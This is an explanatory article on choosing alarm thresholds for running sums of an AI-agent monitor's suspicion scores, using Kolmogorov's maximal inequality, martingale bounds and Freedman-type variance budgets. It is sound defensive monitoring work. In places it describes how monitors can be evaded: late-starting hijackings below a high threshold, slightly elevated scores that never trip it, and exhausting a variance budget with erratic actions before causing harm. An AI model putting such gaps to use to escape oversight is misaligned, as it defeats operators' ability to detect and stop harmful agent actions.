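# False-alarm limits for running sums of an AI monitor's scores: Kolmogorov's maximal inequality and adaptive agents

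## What is a false alarm when an AI agent is scored at every step?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions and chooses each action based on earlier results. For instance, a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits source code. Some of these actions can destroy data or expose a password, so developers often run a second program, a monitor, alongside the agent. The monitor gives each action a numerical score for how suspicious it looks. Some monitors add up these scores as the agent works and raise an alarm when the total crosses a fixed threshold.

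Harmless work also looks odd at times, so setting that line too low will interrupt a great deal of it. How high to set it is a problem in probability theory. Kolmogorov's maximal inequality, a classical theorem, limits the chance that a sum of independent random steps with mean zero ever crosses a given line. It seems suited to this problem, except that an agent's steps are not independent, because what the agent does next depends on what it has just seen.

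### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the test file, runs the test, reads the error message, searches the code for the faulty function, and submits a fix after 200 actions. A complete run like this is called an episode, and each action is a step. The monitor gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Opening a source file might score 0.02, installing an unfamiliar package 0.30, and printing the contents of a credentials file 0.60.

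On harmless episodes this monitor's scores average 0.10. After every step the monitor subtracts 0.10 from the new score and adds the difference to a total, the running sum. Writing X₁, X₂ and so on for the scores, the running sum after t steps is

S_t = (X₁ − 0.10) + (X₂ − 0.10) + … + (X_t − 0.10).

If the first three scores are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05, subtracting 0.10 from each gives running sums of −0.08, 0.12 and 0.07. The subtraction makes the running sum of a harmless episode wander around zero. Without it, the sum would rise by about 0.10 a step on ordinary work, and every long episode would end in an alarm. The alarm sounds the first time the running sum reaches a threshold set above zero.

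Two hundred steps is a realistic length for an agent's run. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports median lengths of about 40 turns for a smaller model and 70 to 74 for a larger one on SWE-Bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. Runs are longer on bigger tasks, such as those in *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuild whole programs from scratch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task there, and its longest run reached 1,978 turns.

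### Why add the scores up at all?

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a single step scores very high. That works for an agent that deletes a production database in one command, but works badly when the harm comes from several steps combined. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a shared workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

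Weak signs of this sort can add up. Suppose someone hijacks the coding agent by planting instructions in a file it reads, and its average score per step rises from 0.10 to 0.13. On any one step, that difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over 200 steps it adds 6 to the running sum, while the combined effect of random variation grows more slowly because the ups and downs partly cancel.

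Averaging the scores and comparing the average with the old single-step threshold does not have this effect. If every turn of a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are two turns or twenty, so an alarm set at 0.7 never sounds (Corll, 2026, *Peak + Accumulation*).

Several recent monitors carry evidence from one step to the next:

- For conversations in which a user gradually talks a model into harmful output, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, convert each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtract the benign average and add up the result, resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative.
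- Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, apply the same kind of sum, known as CUSUM, to agents that operate a desktop computer.
- DreamGuard smooths its weaker risk scores with a moving average and a window of recent steps.

The reset in CUSUM keeps a long quiet stretch from delaying the detection of later misbehaviour. In a plain running sum, a hundred very quiet steps at 0.02 would push the total down to −8, and the scores from later misbehaviour would have to raise it from there before anyone noticed. However, Kolmogorov's theorem applies directly to the plain sum, not to CUSUM.

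A developer can use both kinds of alarm. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) has one threshold for the current step and another for the accumulated score. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a cruder form of accumulation: it counts blocked actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier can block an individual action, and the agent then looks for another way. The system stops the agent and turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in the session.

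### Three rates that share a name

"False-alarm rate" can mean at least three things, and the same monitor can look excellent on one of them and useless on another.

For a monitor that stops the agent, the rate that matters is the false-alarm probability per episode, which is the chance that a benign episode triggers an alarm at any step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the monitor's statistic ever exceeds the threshold during a successful run, however many steps the run takes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for outputs that are in fact safe. The statistic exceeds the threshold at some step exactly when its highest value does, so a false-alarm limit has to cover the maximum of the running sum, not just its value at the end of the episode.

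The definition doesn't specify which episodes count as benign. Sadhuka and colleagues count runs that reach a correct answer, so an alarm on an honest failure is correct by their definition. The same alarm would be false for a monitor that looks for sabotage or hijacking. The probability of a false alarm also depends on the mix of benign episodes over which it is measured. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector that flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

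The rate per step is the share of individual benign actions that the monitor flags. It is easy to measure and always sounds better. Take a test with a 1% chance of error on each step, and suppose for the moment that errors on different steps are independent. The chance of getting through one step without a false alarm is 0.99, the chance of getting through 200 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, and so the chance of at least one false alarm is

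1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If errors are independent, a monitor that is right about 99 of every 100 benign steps would interrupt about 87 of every 100 benign episodes that last 200 steps. Statisticians call this the problem of repeated looks. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% per episode, the test at each step may err only about once in 20,000 benign steps. This limit also works without independence, because the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. But a test that strict responds only to extreme scores, so it misses the weak signs that are the reason for adding up scores.

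The same arithmetic applies to real monitors. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Over 200 independent calls, that would mean at least one false block in 55% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that even this small rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false positive ended the session, which is why a block only makes the agent retry. At the payroll company Gusto, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions included a block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so at most about 10% of sessions included a false one. Short sessions could explain much of the gap between this figure and 55%, as could errors concentrated in a few sessions.

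Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured such bunching. His detector uses a language model's internal activations to warn that the model is about to give away a secret under pressure from another agent. He set it to flag 5% of calls in control episodes where nobody asked for the secret. Episodes in which the model was pressed but always refused had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags clustered in the same episodes. Clustering therefore reduced false alarms only a little, and the independent calculation was still a fair estimate.

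The remaining rate is the share of alarms that are false. A person who has to investigate alarms cares about this one most, and it depends on something outside the monitor's control, namely how common bad episodes are. Let π be the share of episodes that are bad, F the false-alarm probability per episode, and D the probability that the monitor catches a bad one. Then

share of alarms that are false = (1 − π)F / [(1 − π)F + πD].

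Abbasi and colleagues worked through this for their detector, which caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the same 2% rate, a monitor that kept F at 1% and caught 80% of bad episodes would do much better, with about 38% of its alarms false. If only one episode in a thousand were bad, 93% of the same monitor's alarms would be false. A guarantee on F is therefore useful, but it doesn't ensure that a given alarm is probably real. It also doesn't limit missed attacks, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has an F of zero.

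### History, conditional mean, independence, correlation

Both the 87% calculation and Kolmogorov's theorem assume independence. We need a few ideas from probability to see how an agent affects that assumption.

The history at a given step is everything that happened earlier in the episode: the instructions, the agent's actions, their results, and the scores. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should describe each response of a language-model system as a draw from a distribution that depends on the history.

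The conditional mean is the average of the next score over all the ways the episode might continue, given its history. Suppose the coding agent's last command succeeded three times in four, and the next score then averages 0.05. One time in four the command failed with "permission denied", the agent starts trying other approaches, and the next score averages 0.25. The overall mean is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10, the same as the benign figure, but the conditional mean is not 0.10 after either history. A monitor that always subtracts 0.10 subtracts too much after a success and too little after a failure.

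The conditional variance measures the spread of the next score given the history, and it can change while the conditional mean stays the same. After a quiet step the next score might always be 0.10, and after a risky one it might be 0 or 0.20 with equal chance. The mean is 0.10 in both cases, but the running sum varies more after the risky step.

Two scores are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. If the monitor scored 200 actions, each from a different episode picked at random, the first 199 scores would not help predict the last. Within one episode, scores are almost never independent. Sadhuka and colleagues state that scores from such monitors are generally not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

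Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent. Two scores are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, meaning that the product of their deviations from their means averages to zero. Uncorrelated scores can still be strongly related, as long as the relationship has no overall upward or downward linear trend. Suppose the first score is 0, 0.10 or 0.20, each with probability one third. If it is 0.10, the next score is 0; otherwise the next score is 0.15. Both scores have mean 0.10, and their covariance is zero because the cases 0 and 0.20 cancel, even though the first score completely determines the second.

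Correlation affects how much a sum can vary. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so the variances add when every covariance is zero.

### How high must the line be?

The running example from here on is a benign episode of 200 steps. Each score lies between 0 and 1, with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.10. The operator will accept at most a 1% chance of a false alarm per episode.

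If the scores are uncorrelated, the final running sum has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √200, or about 1.41. At the other extreme, all 200 scores in an episode are equal, so some episodes are suspicious throughout and others are quiet throughout, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.10 × 200, or 20. This is about fourteen times as large, even though each single score has the same mean and standard deviation in both cases.

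If the scores are fully independent, which is the favourable case, the sum of 200 scores closely follows a bell curve and exceeds 3.3 in about 1% of benign episodes. A threshold of 3.3 therefore gives a 1% false-alarm probability if the operator checks only once, at the end. An operator who checks after every step also flags episodes whose sum rose above 3.3 and then fell back, which raises the probability to nearly 2%, so keeping it at 1% requires a higher threshold. This increase is far smaller than the jump from 1% to 87%, because each running sum contains all the terms of the one before it, and so the 200 checks are far from independent tests.

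Raising the line makes the monitor miss more hijacked agents. The hijacked agent with scores averaging 0.13 brings the running sum to about 6 by the end of the episode, and one averaging 0.20 brings it to about 20. A line at 5 would usually catch the first agent late in the run, but a line at 15 would almost always miss it. So the operator wants the lowest line that guarantees the 1% limit. The bell curve can't guarantee that limit for an agent, because it is only an approximation and it relied on the scores being independent.

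## What does Kolmogorov's inequality say, and what threshold does it give?

The line at 3.3 came from the bell curve, which is only an approximation, and it kept false alarms to 1% only for an operator who checks once, at the end. For independent scores, Kolmogorov's maximal inequality gives a guaranteed upper limit on the chance that the running sum crosses a line at any step, and it requires only the scores' means and variances. For the 200-step episode, the same 1% limit puts the line at about 14, much higher than 3.3.

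### From one check to two hundred

An older result, Chebyshev's inequality, deals with a single check. Let V be the variance of the final running sum S_n. For any λ above zero,

P(|S_n| ≥ λ) ≤ V/λ².

The running sum has mean zero, so the average of S_n² over all benign episodes is V. In every episode where |S_n| reaches λ, S_n² is at least λ², so the share of such episodes is at most V/λ². In the running example, V = 200 × 0.10² = 2.

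An operator who checks the running sum after every step could apply Chebyshev's inequality to each of the 200 running sums and add up the bounds on the chance of a false alarm. This is valid, but keeping the total at 1% would require a threshold of 142, which is too high to be useful. A single score can add at most 0.90 to the running sum, so even an agent with the highest possible score on every action would need 158 steps to set off the alarm.

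Kolmogorov's inequality covers all 200 checks at once. Let X₁, …, X_n be independent scores with finite variances, and let S_k be the sum of the first k scores after subtracting from each one its own mean. Then

P(max |S_k| ≥ λ) ≤ [Var(X₁) + … + Var(X_n)]/λ²,

where the maximum runs over k = 1, …, n. The right-hand side is V/λ² again. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kolmogorov inequality* calls the result remarkable for exactly this reason: the limit for the highest of all the sums is the same as Chebyshev's limit for the last one. So the operator can look after every step without raising the line at all.

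Savage's handbook *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type* (1961) gives a manufacturing example close to the monitor's problem. Someone builds an assembly from many parts, each slightly off its intended size, and wants to know the chance that the cumulative error ever exceeds a tolerance.

The steps don't have to have the same distribution. If the first 150 actions of every episode are routine, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the last 50 are riskier, with a standard deviation of 0.18, the variances add up to 150 × 0.0025 + 50 × 0.0324 = 1.995. The inequality then gives almost the same threshold as for 200 identical steps. The means can also differ, provided the monitor subtracts the correct mean at each step.

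Andrei Kolmogorov published the inequality in German, as Kolmogoroff (1928), in *Über die Summen durch den Zufall bestimmter unabhängiger Größen* ("On sums of independent quantities determined by chance"). In the collective obituary by Kendall, Batchelor and colleagues (1990), *Andrei Nikolaevich Kolmogorov*, David Kendall instead traces the inequality to a 1925 paper by Kolmogorov and Aleksandr Khinchin, while Nicholas Bingham places it in the 1928 paper. Later papers, such as Lita da Silva's *A maximal inequality for dependent random variables* (2022), also give 1928. The 1928 paper also contains a companion lower bound, which matters for episodes with no fixed length.

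Kolmogorov wanted the inequality for questions about infinite sequences, above all for the strong law of large numbers. Under this law, the average of independent measurements converges to the true mean with probability one as the number of measurements grows. Proving this involves showing that the chance of a late, large deviation shrinks towards zero. The proof works whether the bound on that chance is ten or a thousand times too big, but the difference matters a great deal when the bound is used to set a monitor's threshold.

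### The proof, line by line

*Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (Lo, 2018) gives the standard proof, which works by sorting the episodes by the step at which the running sum first crosses the line. E stands for the expected value, the average over all benign episodes.

1. Let B_k be the event that |S_k| ≥ λ while |S₁|, …, |S_{k−1}| were all below λ. An episode has at most one first crossing, so these events don't overlap, and the chance that the sum ever crosses is P(B₁) + … + P(B_n).
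2. Let I_k equal 1 if B_k happens and 0 if it doesn't. Since S_n² is never negative, leaving out the episodes that never cross can only lower its average. Therefore V = E[S_n²] ≥ E[S_n² I₁] + … + E[S_n² I_n].
3. Take one term of this sum and write S_n as S_k + (S_n − S_k), the total at the crossing plus everything after it. Squaring gives E[S_n² I_k] = E[S_k² I_k] + 2E[S_k I_k (S_n − S_k)] + E[(S_n − S_k)² I_k].
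4. **The middle term, the cross term, is zero.** S_k I_k depends only on the first k scores, and S_n − S_k only on the later ones. For independent scores the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, E[S_k I_k] × E[S_n − S_k], and the second factor is zero because every step has mean zero.
5. The last term in step 3 is the average of a square, so dropping it can only lower the total. Whenever B_k happens, S_k² is at least λ². Hence E[S_n² I_k] ≥ λ² P(B_k).
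6. Adding these up over k gives V ≥ λ² × P(the sum ever crosses). Dividing by λ² completes the proof.

Only step 4 of the proof uses the full strength of independence. The formula for V as a sum of variances also relies on independence, but zero covariance between the scores would be enough there. For the coding agent, step 4 requires that once the running sum has crossed the line, the rest of the episode neither lowers nor raises it on average. This requirement is weaker than independence. Rényi (1961) points out in *On Kolmogoroff's Inequality* that it is enough for each step in the running sum to have conditional mean zero given the earlier ones.

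The proof leaves out three quantities. Step 2 leaves out the variation in episodes that never cross the line, and step 5 leaves out both the movement after the crossing and the amount by which the sum overshoots the line. When all three are zero, the inequality becomes an equality. This happens, for example, with two tosses of a fair coin, where each toss counts +1 or −1 and the line is at 2. The sum reaches +2 or −2 with probability 1/2, and the bound V/λ² is 2/2², which is also 1/2. The bound therefore cannot be improved in general.

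### The line for 200 steps

Setting V/λ² equal to the accepted false-alarm probability gives

λ = √(V/0.01) = √(200 × 0.01/0.01) = √200 ≈ 14.1.

The line is at ten times the final sum's standard deviation of 1.41. The factor of ten depends only on the 1% limit (1/√0.01 = 10), so it is the same for any scores. Lecture notes from UC Irvine give the example of a random walk with steps of +1 and −1, which has at least a 99% probability of staying within 10√n of its starting point for all of its first n steps. An episode four times as long needs a line twice as high. The same line also covers an episode that stops before step 200, because a shorter run has fewer chances to cross it.

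The operator rarely knows the variance exactly. Savage notes that an upper bound on it also works but gives a weaker result. An underestimate is more dangerous. If the true standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.10, V would be 4.5, and a line at 14.1 would only guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 4.5/200, or 2.25%.

Kolmogorov's inequality also covers runs in which the sum falls to −14.1, meaning that the agent looks unusually harmless. A monitor has no use for that half of the guarantee, and giving it up should allow a lower line. Marshall (1960), in *A One-Sided Analog of Kolmogorov's Inequality*, worked out by how much. The derivation changes the proof above in one respect. Choose a number c ≥ 0, and follow (S_n + c)² instead of S_n². Its expected value is V + c², because the mean of S_n is zero. When the sum first rises to λ or above, the square is at least (λ + c)², and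 the cross term vanishes for the same reason as before. Therefore

P(max S_k ≥ λ) ≤ (V + c²)/(λ + c)².

This holds for every c, so one can choose the best. The right-hand side is smallest at c = V/λ, where it equals

V/(V + λ²).

Setting this to 0.01 with V = 2 gives λ² = 198 and λ = 14.07, which is less than 0.1 below the two-sided threshold. The extra V in the denominator hardly matters when λ is large. Dropping one side of the guarantee doesn't halve the bound, because the two-sided bound already allows for the case in which all the large deviations are on the same side.

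### How loose is it?

Other methods give much lower lines for the same 200 independent scores.

The bell curve gives the lowest threshold. For many small independent steps, the path of the running sum looks like Brownian motion, the continuous random path that physicists use to model a particle jostled in a liquid. Kendall and colleagues credit Monroe Donsker with the general theorem, in 1952, after earlier work by Paul Erdős and Mark Kac. Brownian motion obeys the reflection principle: once the path touches a line, it is equally likely to end above or below it. The chance of ever touching the line is therefore twice the chance of ending above it. For 200 scores with a total variance of 2, the chance of touching a line at 3.6 is 1%. A version of the factor of two holds without approximation when the steps are symmetric. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lévy inequality*, the highest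 sum is then at most twice as likely to reach a given level as the last sum is.

An operator can't simply adopt 3.6, because the approximation can underestimate the false-alarm rate. For example, a monitor might give a score of 1 to one benign action in 82, at random, and about 0.089 to the rest. Its scores have mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.10, as in the running example, but the running sum crosses 3.6 in about 2% of benign episodes, twice the accepted rate.

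A guarantee that comes much closer to the bell curve uses one more fact, the size of the largest possible step. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, trace its history. Sergei Bernstein proposed the original inequality in 1911 for a single check, and David Freedman proved a bound of this type for the whole path in 1975. If no step adds more than b to the running sum, a common form is

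P(max S_k ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−λ²/[2(V + bλ/3)]).

Here b = 0.90, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm limit is 5.9. Freedman's own formula is more complicated but slightly sharper, and gives a threshold of 5.5.

The simplest form of Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality uses only the range of the scores. When each score lies in an interval of length 1, the bound is exp(−2λ²/n), and the threshold is 21.5. Hoeffding also considered extending the bound from the last check to every check up to a fixed step. The threshold is so high because the range alone allows for scores that keep jumping between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.10.

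| Method | What it uses, besides independence and the mean it subtracts | Line for a 1% limit | Step at which an excess of 0.20 per step reaches the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with reflection | Variance (approximation, no guarantee) | 3.6 | 19 |
| Bernstein–Freedman | Variance and largest step | 5.9 | 30 |
| Kolmogorov, one-sided | Variance | 14.07 | 71 |
| Kolmogorov, two-sided | Variance | 14.1 | 71 |
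| Hoeffding | Range | 21.5 | 108 |

Kolmogorov's bound is tighter here than Hoeffding's simplest one, but no tighter than Hoeffding's sharper formula, which uses the mean of 0.10. Scores between 0 and 1 with such a low mean can't be high very often, so the formula puts the line at 14.0. An operator can therefore get the same line from Hoeffding without knowing the variance as from Kolmogorov with the exact variance.

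The gap widens as the accepted error gets smaller. At 10%, the lines are close, with Kolmogorov's two-sided line at 4.5 and the Bernstein–Freedman line at 3.8. At 0.1% they are 44.7 and 7.7, and even the simplest Hoeffding line, at 26.3, is well below Kolmogorov's. Cutting the error by a factor of ten multiplies Kolmogorov's line by √10, or about 3.2, because his bound shrinks only with the square of λ, while the other bounds shrink exponentially.

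With the line fixed at 14.1, Kolmogorov's inequality guarantees false alarms in at most one benign episode in 100. For the same independent scores, the Bernstein–Freedman formula guarantees at most one in 9 million.

### Why the variance alone can't do better

No proof that uses only the variance could close this gap, because Kolmogorov's threshold is almost exactly right for some independent steps. Suppose each step has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a jump of 14.1, up or down with equal probability, and is otherwise zero. Its mean is zero and its variance is 200/20,000 = 0.01, the same as in the running example. The first jump takes the sum to the threshold, and the chance of at least one jump in 200 steps is 0.995%. A guarantee that covers all independent steps with this variance therefore can't set the threshold much lower.

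*Generalized Kolmogorov Inequalities for Martingales* (Gilat and Sudderth, 1976) explains the one-sided case with a gambler. The gambler may make any sequence of fair bets whose total variance stays within an allowance V, and wants the best chance of reaching a gain of λ. The best plan is to use the whole allowance on a single bet, which succeeds with probability exactly V/(V + λ²). With a variance of 2 and a target of 14.07, this bet wins 14.07 with probability 1% and loses 0.142 otherwise. This also explains why checking 200 times requires no higher threshold than checking once. In the worst case the sum jumps once and stays where it lands, so a single check at the end would also detect it.

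Monitor scores can't behave like this, because the largest possible step is 0.90, and even a run of maximum scores takes 16 steps to reach 14.1. The variance doesn't reflect this limit. A variance of 0.01 fits a score that usually moves by 0.10, but it also fits one that almost never moves and occasionally jumps by 14. Savage notes that equality in such bounds occurs only in exceptional cases, and that a better inequality may exist if those cases are known to be impossible. He also calls Chebyshev's inequality a very poor estimate of large deviations when the distribution is normal.

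The exponential bounds use the limit on step size by replacing the square in the proof with an exponential function. In Chebyshev's argument, an episode above the line contributes at least λ² to an average that can't exceed V. If we instead average e^{θS_n} for some positive number θ, the episode contributes at least e^{θλ}. This grows much faster than λ², so such episodes must be much rarer. The argument requires a bound on the average of the exponential. Limiting the size of each step provides one, but limiting only the variance doesn't, because a rare, enormous step could still make the average huge. Kolmogorov used exponential bounds of this kind in 1929 to prove the law of the iterated logarithm, a precise result on how far a random sum strays in the long run. If scores between 0 and 1 are independent, an operator with a 1% limit has no reason to prefer his 1928 inequality to the Bernstein–Freedman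 bound.

### What the high line costs in detection

Suppose someone hijacks the coding agent at the first step, and its scores then average 0.30 instead of 0.10. The running sum now rises by an average of 0.20 a step and reaches 14.1 after 14.1/0.20 = 70.7 steps, so the alarm sounds at about step 71. If the scores still have a standard deviation of 0.10, random variation typically moves this by about four steps either way. With the Bernstein–Freedman line, the alarm sounds at about step 30. The hijacked agent therefore gets about 40 more actions under Kolmogorov's line, although the two lines nominally give the same guarantee on false alarms.

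If a hijacking begins after step 130, too few steps remain for an excess of 0.20 per step to add up to the threshold of 14.1, so the episode will usually end without an alarm. With a threshold of 5.9, an attack can begin as late as step 171 and still be expected to trigger an alarm.

A threshold of 14.1 usually misses agents whose scores are only slightly above the benign mean. To reach it within 200 steps, the scores must exceed that mean by an average of at least 0.071, so an agent averaging less than about 0.17 will usually stay below the threshold for the whole episode. The earlier hijacked agent averages 0.13. If its scores vary as benign ones do, its running sum crosses a threshold of 3.6 in about 95% of episodes and one of 5.9 in a little over half, but almost never reaches 14.1.

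## Can independence be dropped if each step is fair given the past?

Yes, and Kolmogorov's line stays at 14.1. His proof needed full independence only to make the cross term vanish, and that term also vanishes when every step of the running sum has conditional mean zero. A step is fair in this sense if, whatever has happened in the episode so far, the next score is on average equal to the amount the monitor subtracts from it.

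### The cross term again

The cross term is the average of S_k I_k (S_n − S_k), where I_k marks the episodes that first cross the line at step k. Sort the benign episodes by their history up to that step. Episodes with the same history have the same S_k and the same I_k, so within each group S_k I_k is a constant. The other factor, S_n − S_k, is the sum of the later steps. Step k+1 averages zero in the group because it is fair. Step k+2 averages zero after every possible outcome of step k+1, so it averages zero in the group too, and so on up to step n. The product therefore averages zero in every group:

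E[S_k I_k (S_n − S_k)] = E[S_k I_k × E(S_n − S_k | history up to step k)] = 0.

The same argument shows that fair steps are uncorrelated, so V is still the sum of their variances, which is 2 in the running example. Zero correlation alone would not be enough, because I_k selects particular histories, and uncorrelated steps can still average more than zero after those histories.

A running total of fair steps is a martingale. Joseph Doob put the argument in a general form that applies to any nonnegative process M whose expected next value is never below its present value:

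P(max M_k ≥ x) ≤ E[M_n]/x.

The square of a martingale is such a process, because its expected next value is the present value plus the conditional variance of the next step. Setting M = S² and x = λ² gives V/λ² again. *Lectures on Probability Theory* (2020) states this martingale version under Kolmogorov's name, while *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) credits both men. The one-sided bound V/(V + λ²) also holds for martingales, and Marshall's 1960 paper extended it to continuous time.

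Paul Lévy used the condition that each step is fair given the past in the 1930s to study sums of dependent variables (Mazliak, 2009, *How Paul Lévy saw Jean Ville and Martingales*). According to *Methods and Conversations in (Post)Modern Thermodynamics* (2023), he treated it as a technical assumption for extending the central limit theorem. Jean Ville then named martingales in his thesis and studied them in their own right, and Doob's book on stochastic processes made them a standard tool after the Second World War.

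### What the agent may do

*Donald Burkholder's work in martingales and analysis* (2010) illustrates fair steps with a gambler who may choose each game based on all earlier wins and losses, as long as every game has expectation zero. An agent can choose its actions in the same way. Suppose the coding agent can either edit a file, which always scores 0.10, or run a script, which scores 0 or 0.20 with equal chance. It may run scripts only after a failed test, late in the episode, or when the running sum is already high. Its scores are then far from independent, and their distribution changes from step to step. Still, no rule for choosing between the two actions can raise the false-alarm probability at 14.1 above 1%, because each action's score has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of at most 0.10.

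The history in this argument only has to include the earlier scores, because they determine whether the sum has crossed the line. An operator therefore needs to show that the earlier scores can't be used to predict whether the next one will be above or below average, but not that scores are fair given everything the agent knows.

### A ceiling on the mean is enough

An operator will rarely know the conditional mean exactly, but an upper bound on it is enough because the alarm only responds to high sums. Suppose the monitor subtracts 0.10 from each score and the benign conditional mean never exceeds 0.10. Each step is then a fair part (the score minus its own conditional mean) plus a part that is zero or negative. The running sum therefore never exceeds the sum of the fair parts, which is a martingale. The one-sided line of 14.07 still holds, with variances measured around the conditional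 means.

This lets an operator guard against false alarms by accepting slower detection. If benign conditional means range from 0.05 to 0.15, the monitor can subtract 0.15 at every step. When a hijacked agent averages 0.30, the sum then rises by 0.15 a step instead of 0.20, and reaches the alarm line at about step 94 instead of step 71.

An operator who also knows a limit on each step's size and conditional variance can set a much lower line under the same false-alarm ceiling. In *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) prove a maximal bound for independent scores that improves on Bernstein's. They note that it also holds when the conditional mean is at most zero and the conditional variance is capped. The proof replaces the exponential function with a squared excess over a well-chosen level, which grows more slowly and so gives a tighter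 bound. For 200 steps with a conditional variance of at most 0.01 and no step above 0.90, their formula puts the 1% line at 4.8, compared with 5.9 for Bernstein–Freedman. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* concludes that, in general, bounds for martingales are hardly worse than those for independent sums.

The ceiling also needs to hold only until the alarm. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves this for a betting monitor that checks a running system against a condition of this type. The proof replaces every score from the first violation onwards with zero. A zero step is fair, so the altered process satisfies the limit throughout, and it matches the real one until the violation. The same substitution works for the running sum. If the benign ceiling first fails at step 120, the chance of an alarm before then is still at most 1%.

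### When the agent's choices change the variance

Kolmogorov's line only requires the variance to be right on average over benign episodes. The exponential bounds need a stronger condition, which an adaptive agent can easily violate.

Suppose one benign task in nine is noisy, with every score equal to 1 with probability 0.10 and 0 otherwise. In the other eight, every score is exactly 0.10. The conditional mean is 0.10 after every history, and each score has an overall variance of 0.09/9 = 0.01, as in the running example. But a noisy episode has a total variance of 18 rather than 2. Its running sum crosses the Bernstein–Freedman line of 5.9 about 16% of the time, so the false-alarm probability over all episodes is about 1.8%, nearly twice the 1% limit. With Kolmogorov's line at 14.1, the false-alarm probability stays far below the limit.

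Freedman's theorem avoids this problem by counting the variance as the episode goes along. As *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (2011) explains, the controlling quantity is the accumulated conditional variance, which is random when the agent's choices affect it and fixed when the steps are independent. Writing σ_i² for the conditional variance of step i and F for a budget chosen in advance, *High Probability Bounds for Stochastic Subgradient Schemes with Heavy Tailed Noise* (2022) gives the Bernstein–Freedman bound for k fair steps with F in place of V:

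P(S_k > λ and σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≤ F) ≤ exp(−λ²/[2(F + bλ/3)]).

The bound covers only episodes that stay within the variance budget F. A monitor can keep the sum within F by stopping it just before a step that would exceed the budget, a rule that appears in the lecture notes *L² Martingales, Doob Decomposition, L² Inequality, and Kronecker Lemma*. The monitor can tell when to stop because the conditional variance of the next step depends only on the history. The stopped sum is still a martingale, and its total variance is at most F, so Kolmogorov's inequality applies with V = F. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (2024) uses the same stopping method to prove a continuous-time version of Freedman's inequality.

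With F = 2, the lines return to 14.1 for Kolmogorov and 5.9 for Bernstein–Freedman, whatever the agent does. What varies is how long the budget lasts:

| Standard deviation of each step, given the history | Steps until a budget of 2 runs out |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 22 |

The operator also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the monitor stops watching, a hijacked agent can use up the budget with erratic but harmless actions and then do damage. Handing the episode to a person prevents this, but it also interrupts benign work, and the 1% limit doesn't include these handovers. In the example with noisy tasks, one benign episode in nine would end in a handover after 22 steps.

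Another option is a limit that rises as variance accumulates. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) uses an inequality of this kind, which Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage published in 1965. For any positive a and b, the chance that the sum ever reaches a + b(σ₁² + … + σ_t²) is at most 1/(ab + 1). With a = 15 and b = 6.6, that chance is at most 1%, and the limit starts at 15 and rises to 28.2 when the accumulated variance reaches 2. The guarantee holds however long the episode runs, but by the end of an ordinary episode the limit is twice as high as Kolmogorov's.

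All of these methods require the conditional variance, or at least a cap on it. If the operator knows only the conditional mean m and that the scores lie between 0 and 1, the cap is m(1 − m). The square of such a score is never larger than the score, so the average square is at most m, and subtracting m² gives the cap. For m = 0.10 this is 0.09. The total variance over 200 steps can then be as high as 18, and Kolmogorov's line rises to √(18/0.01), or about 42.

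That line is nearly useless because an agent averaging 0.30 raises the sum by only about 40 in 200 steps, so it will usually finish without an alarm. The operator can set a lower line with the same information. Hoeffding's sharper formula uses only the range and the mean, and its proof still holds when 0.10 is an upper bound on the conditional mean. It gives a line of 14.0, the same as for independent scores.

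### Subtracting the expected score

So far the monitor has subtracted the same number at every step. If the benign conditional mean changes, the monitor can subtract that mean instead, which makes the steps fair. The Doob decomposition uses the same idea to split any running total into a part that is predictable one step ahead and a martingale that sums the prediction errors.

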